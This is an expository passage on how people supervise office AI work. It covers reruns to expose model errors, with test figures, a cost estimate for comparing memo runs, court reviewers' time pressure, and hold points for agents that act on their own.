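Supervising AI in an office is in some ways easier than supervising an industrial plant. Friedrichsen notes in *AI and the ironies of automation* that people supervising office AI usually have longer to act than plant operators, who may have only seconds. A lawyer can also discard a contract summary, run the task again and compare the results, an option a plant operator doesn't have with a chemical reaction already under way.

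Ansari and colleagues' results show how much a rerun can help. After they removed the faulty questions from the physics test, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 78.7% of its attempts, but it got 91.4% of the questions right at least once in four attempts. If its mistakes had been independent from one attempt to the next, the second figure would have been 99.8%. It therefore got some questions wrong repeatedly, so several runs can agree on a wrong answer. When runs differ, someone has to work out which answer is right, but the disagreement shows the reviewer where to look.

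Comparing runs is cheap enough to try on the weekly memo. Two extra runs cost about $12, and a lawyer might spend 20 minutes, or $33, comparing the three conclusions. At the error rate and costs used earlier, if a lawyer catches 70% of the errors in the memo's 14 most important claims, the expected loss from the errors they miss is $1,680. The comparison pays for itself if it exposes 3% of those missed errors.

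Friedrichsen warns that many companies give up this advantage by creating their own time pressure: they expect AI to produce work faster than any person could, and then expect a person to keep up with it. For example, attorneys at the Los Angeles court that Worledge and colleagues studied have about four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements in each debt case, because there are so many cases and so few attorneys. Students who applied the guidelines carefully took 14 minutes on average. They found that 4% of the cases in which the court had granted judgment had defects serious enough that it should have refused to grant it.

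The advantage also disappears when an agent can act without waiting for anyone, such as by emailing a supplier. The team still needs hold points and limits built into the software for such actions.
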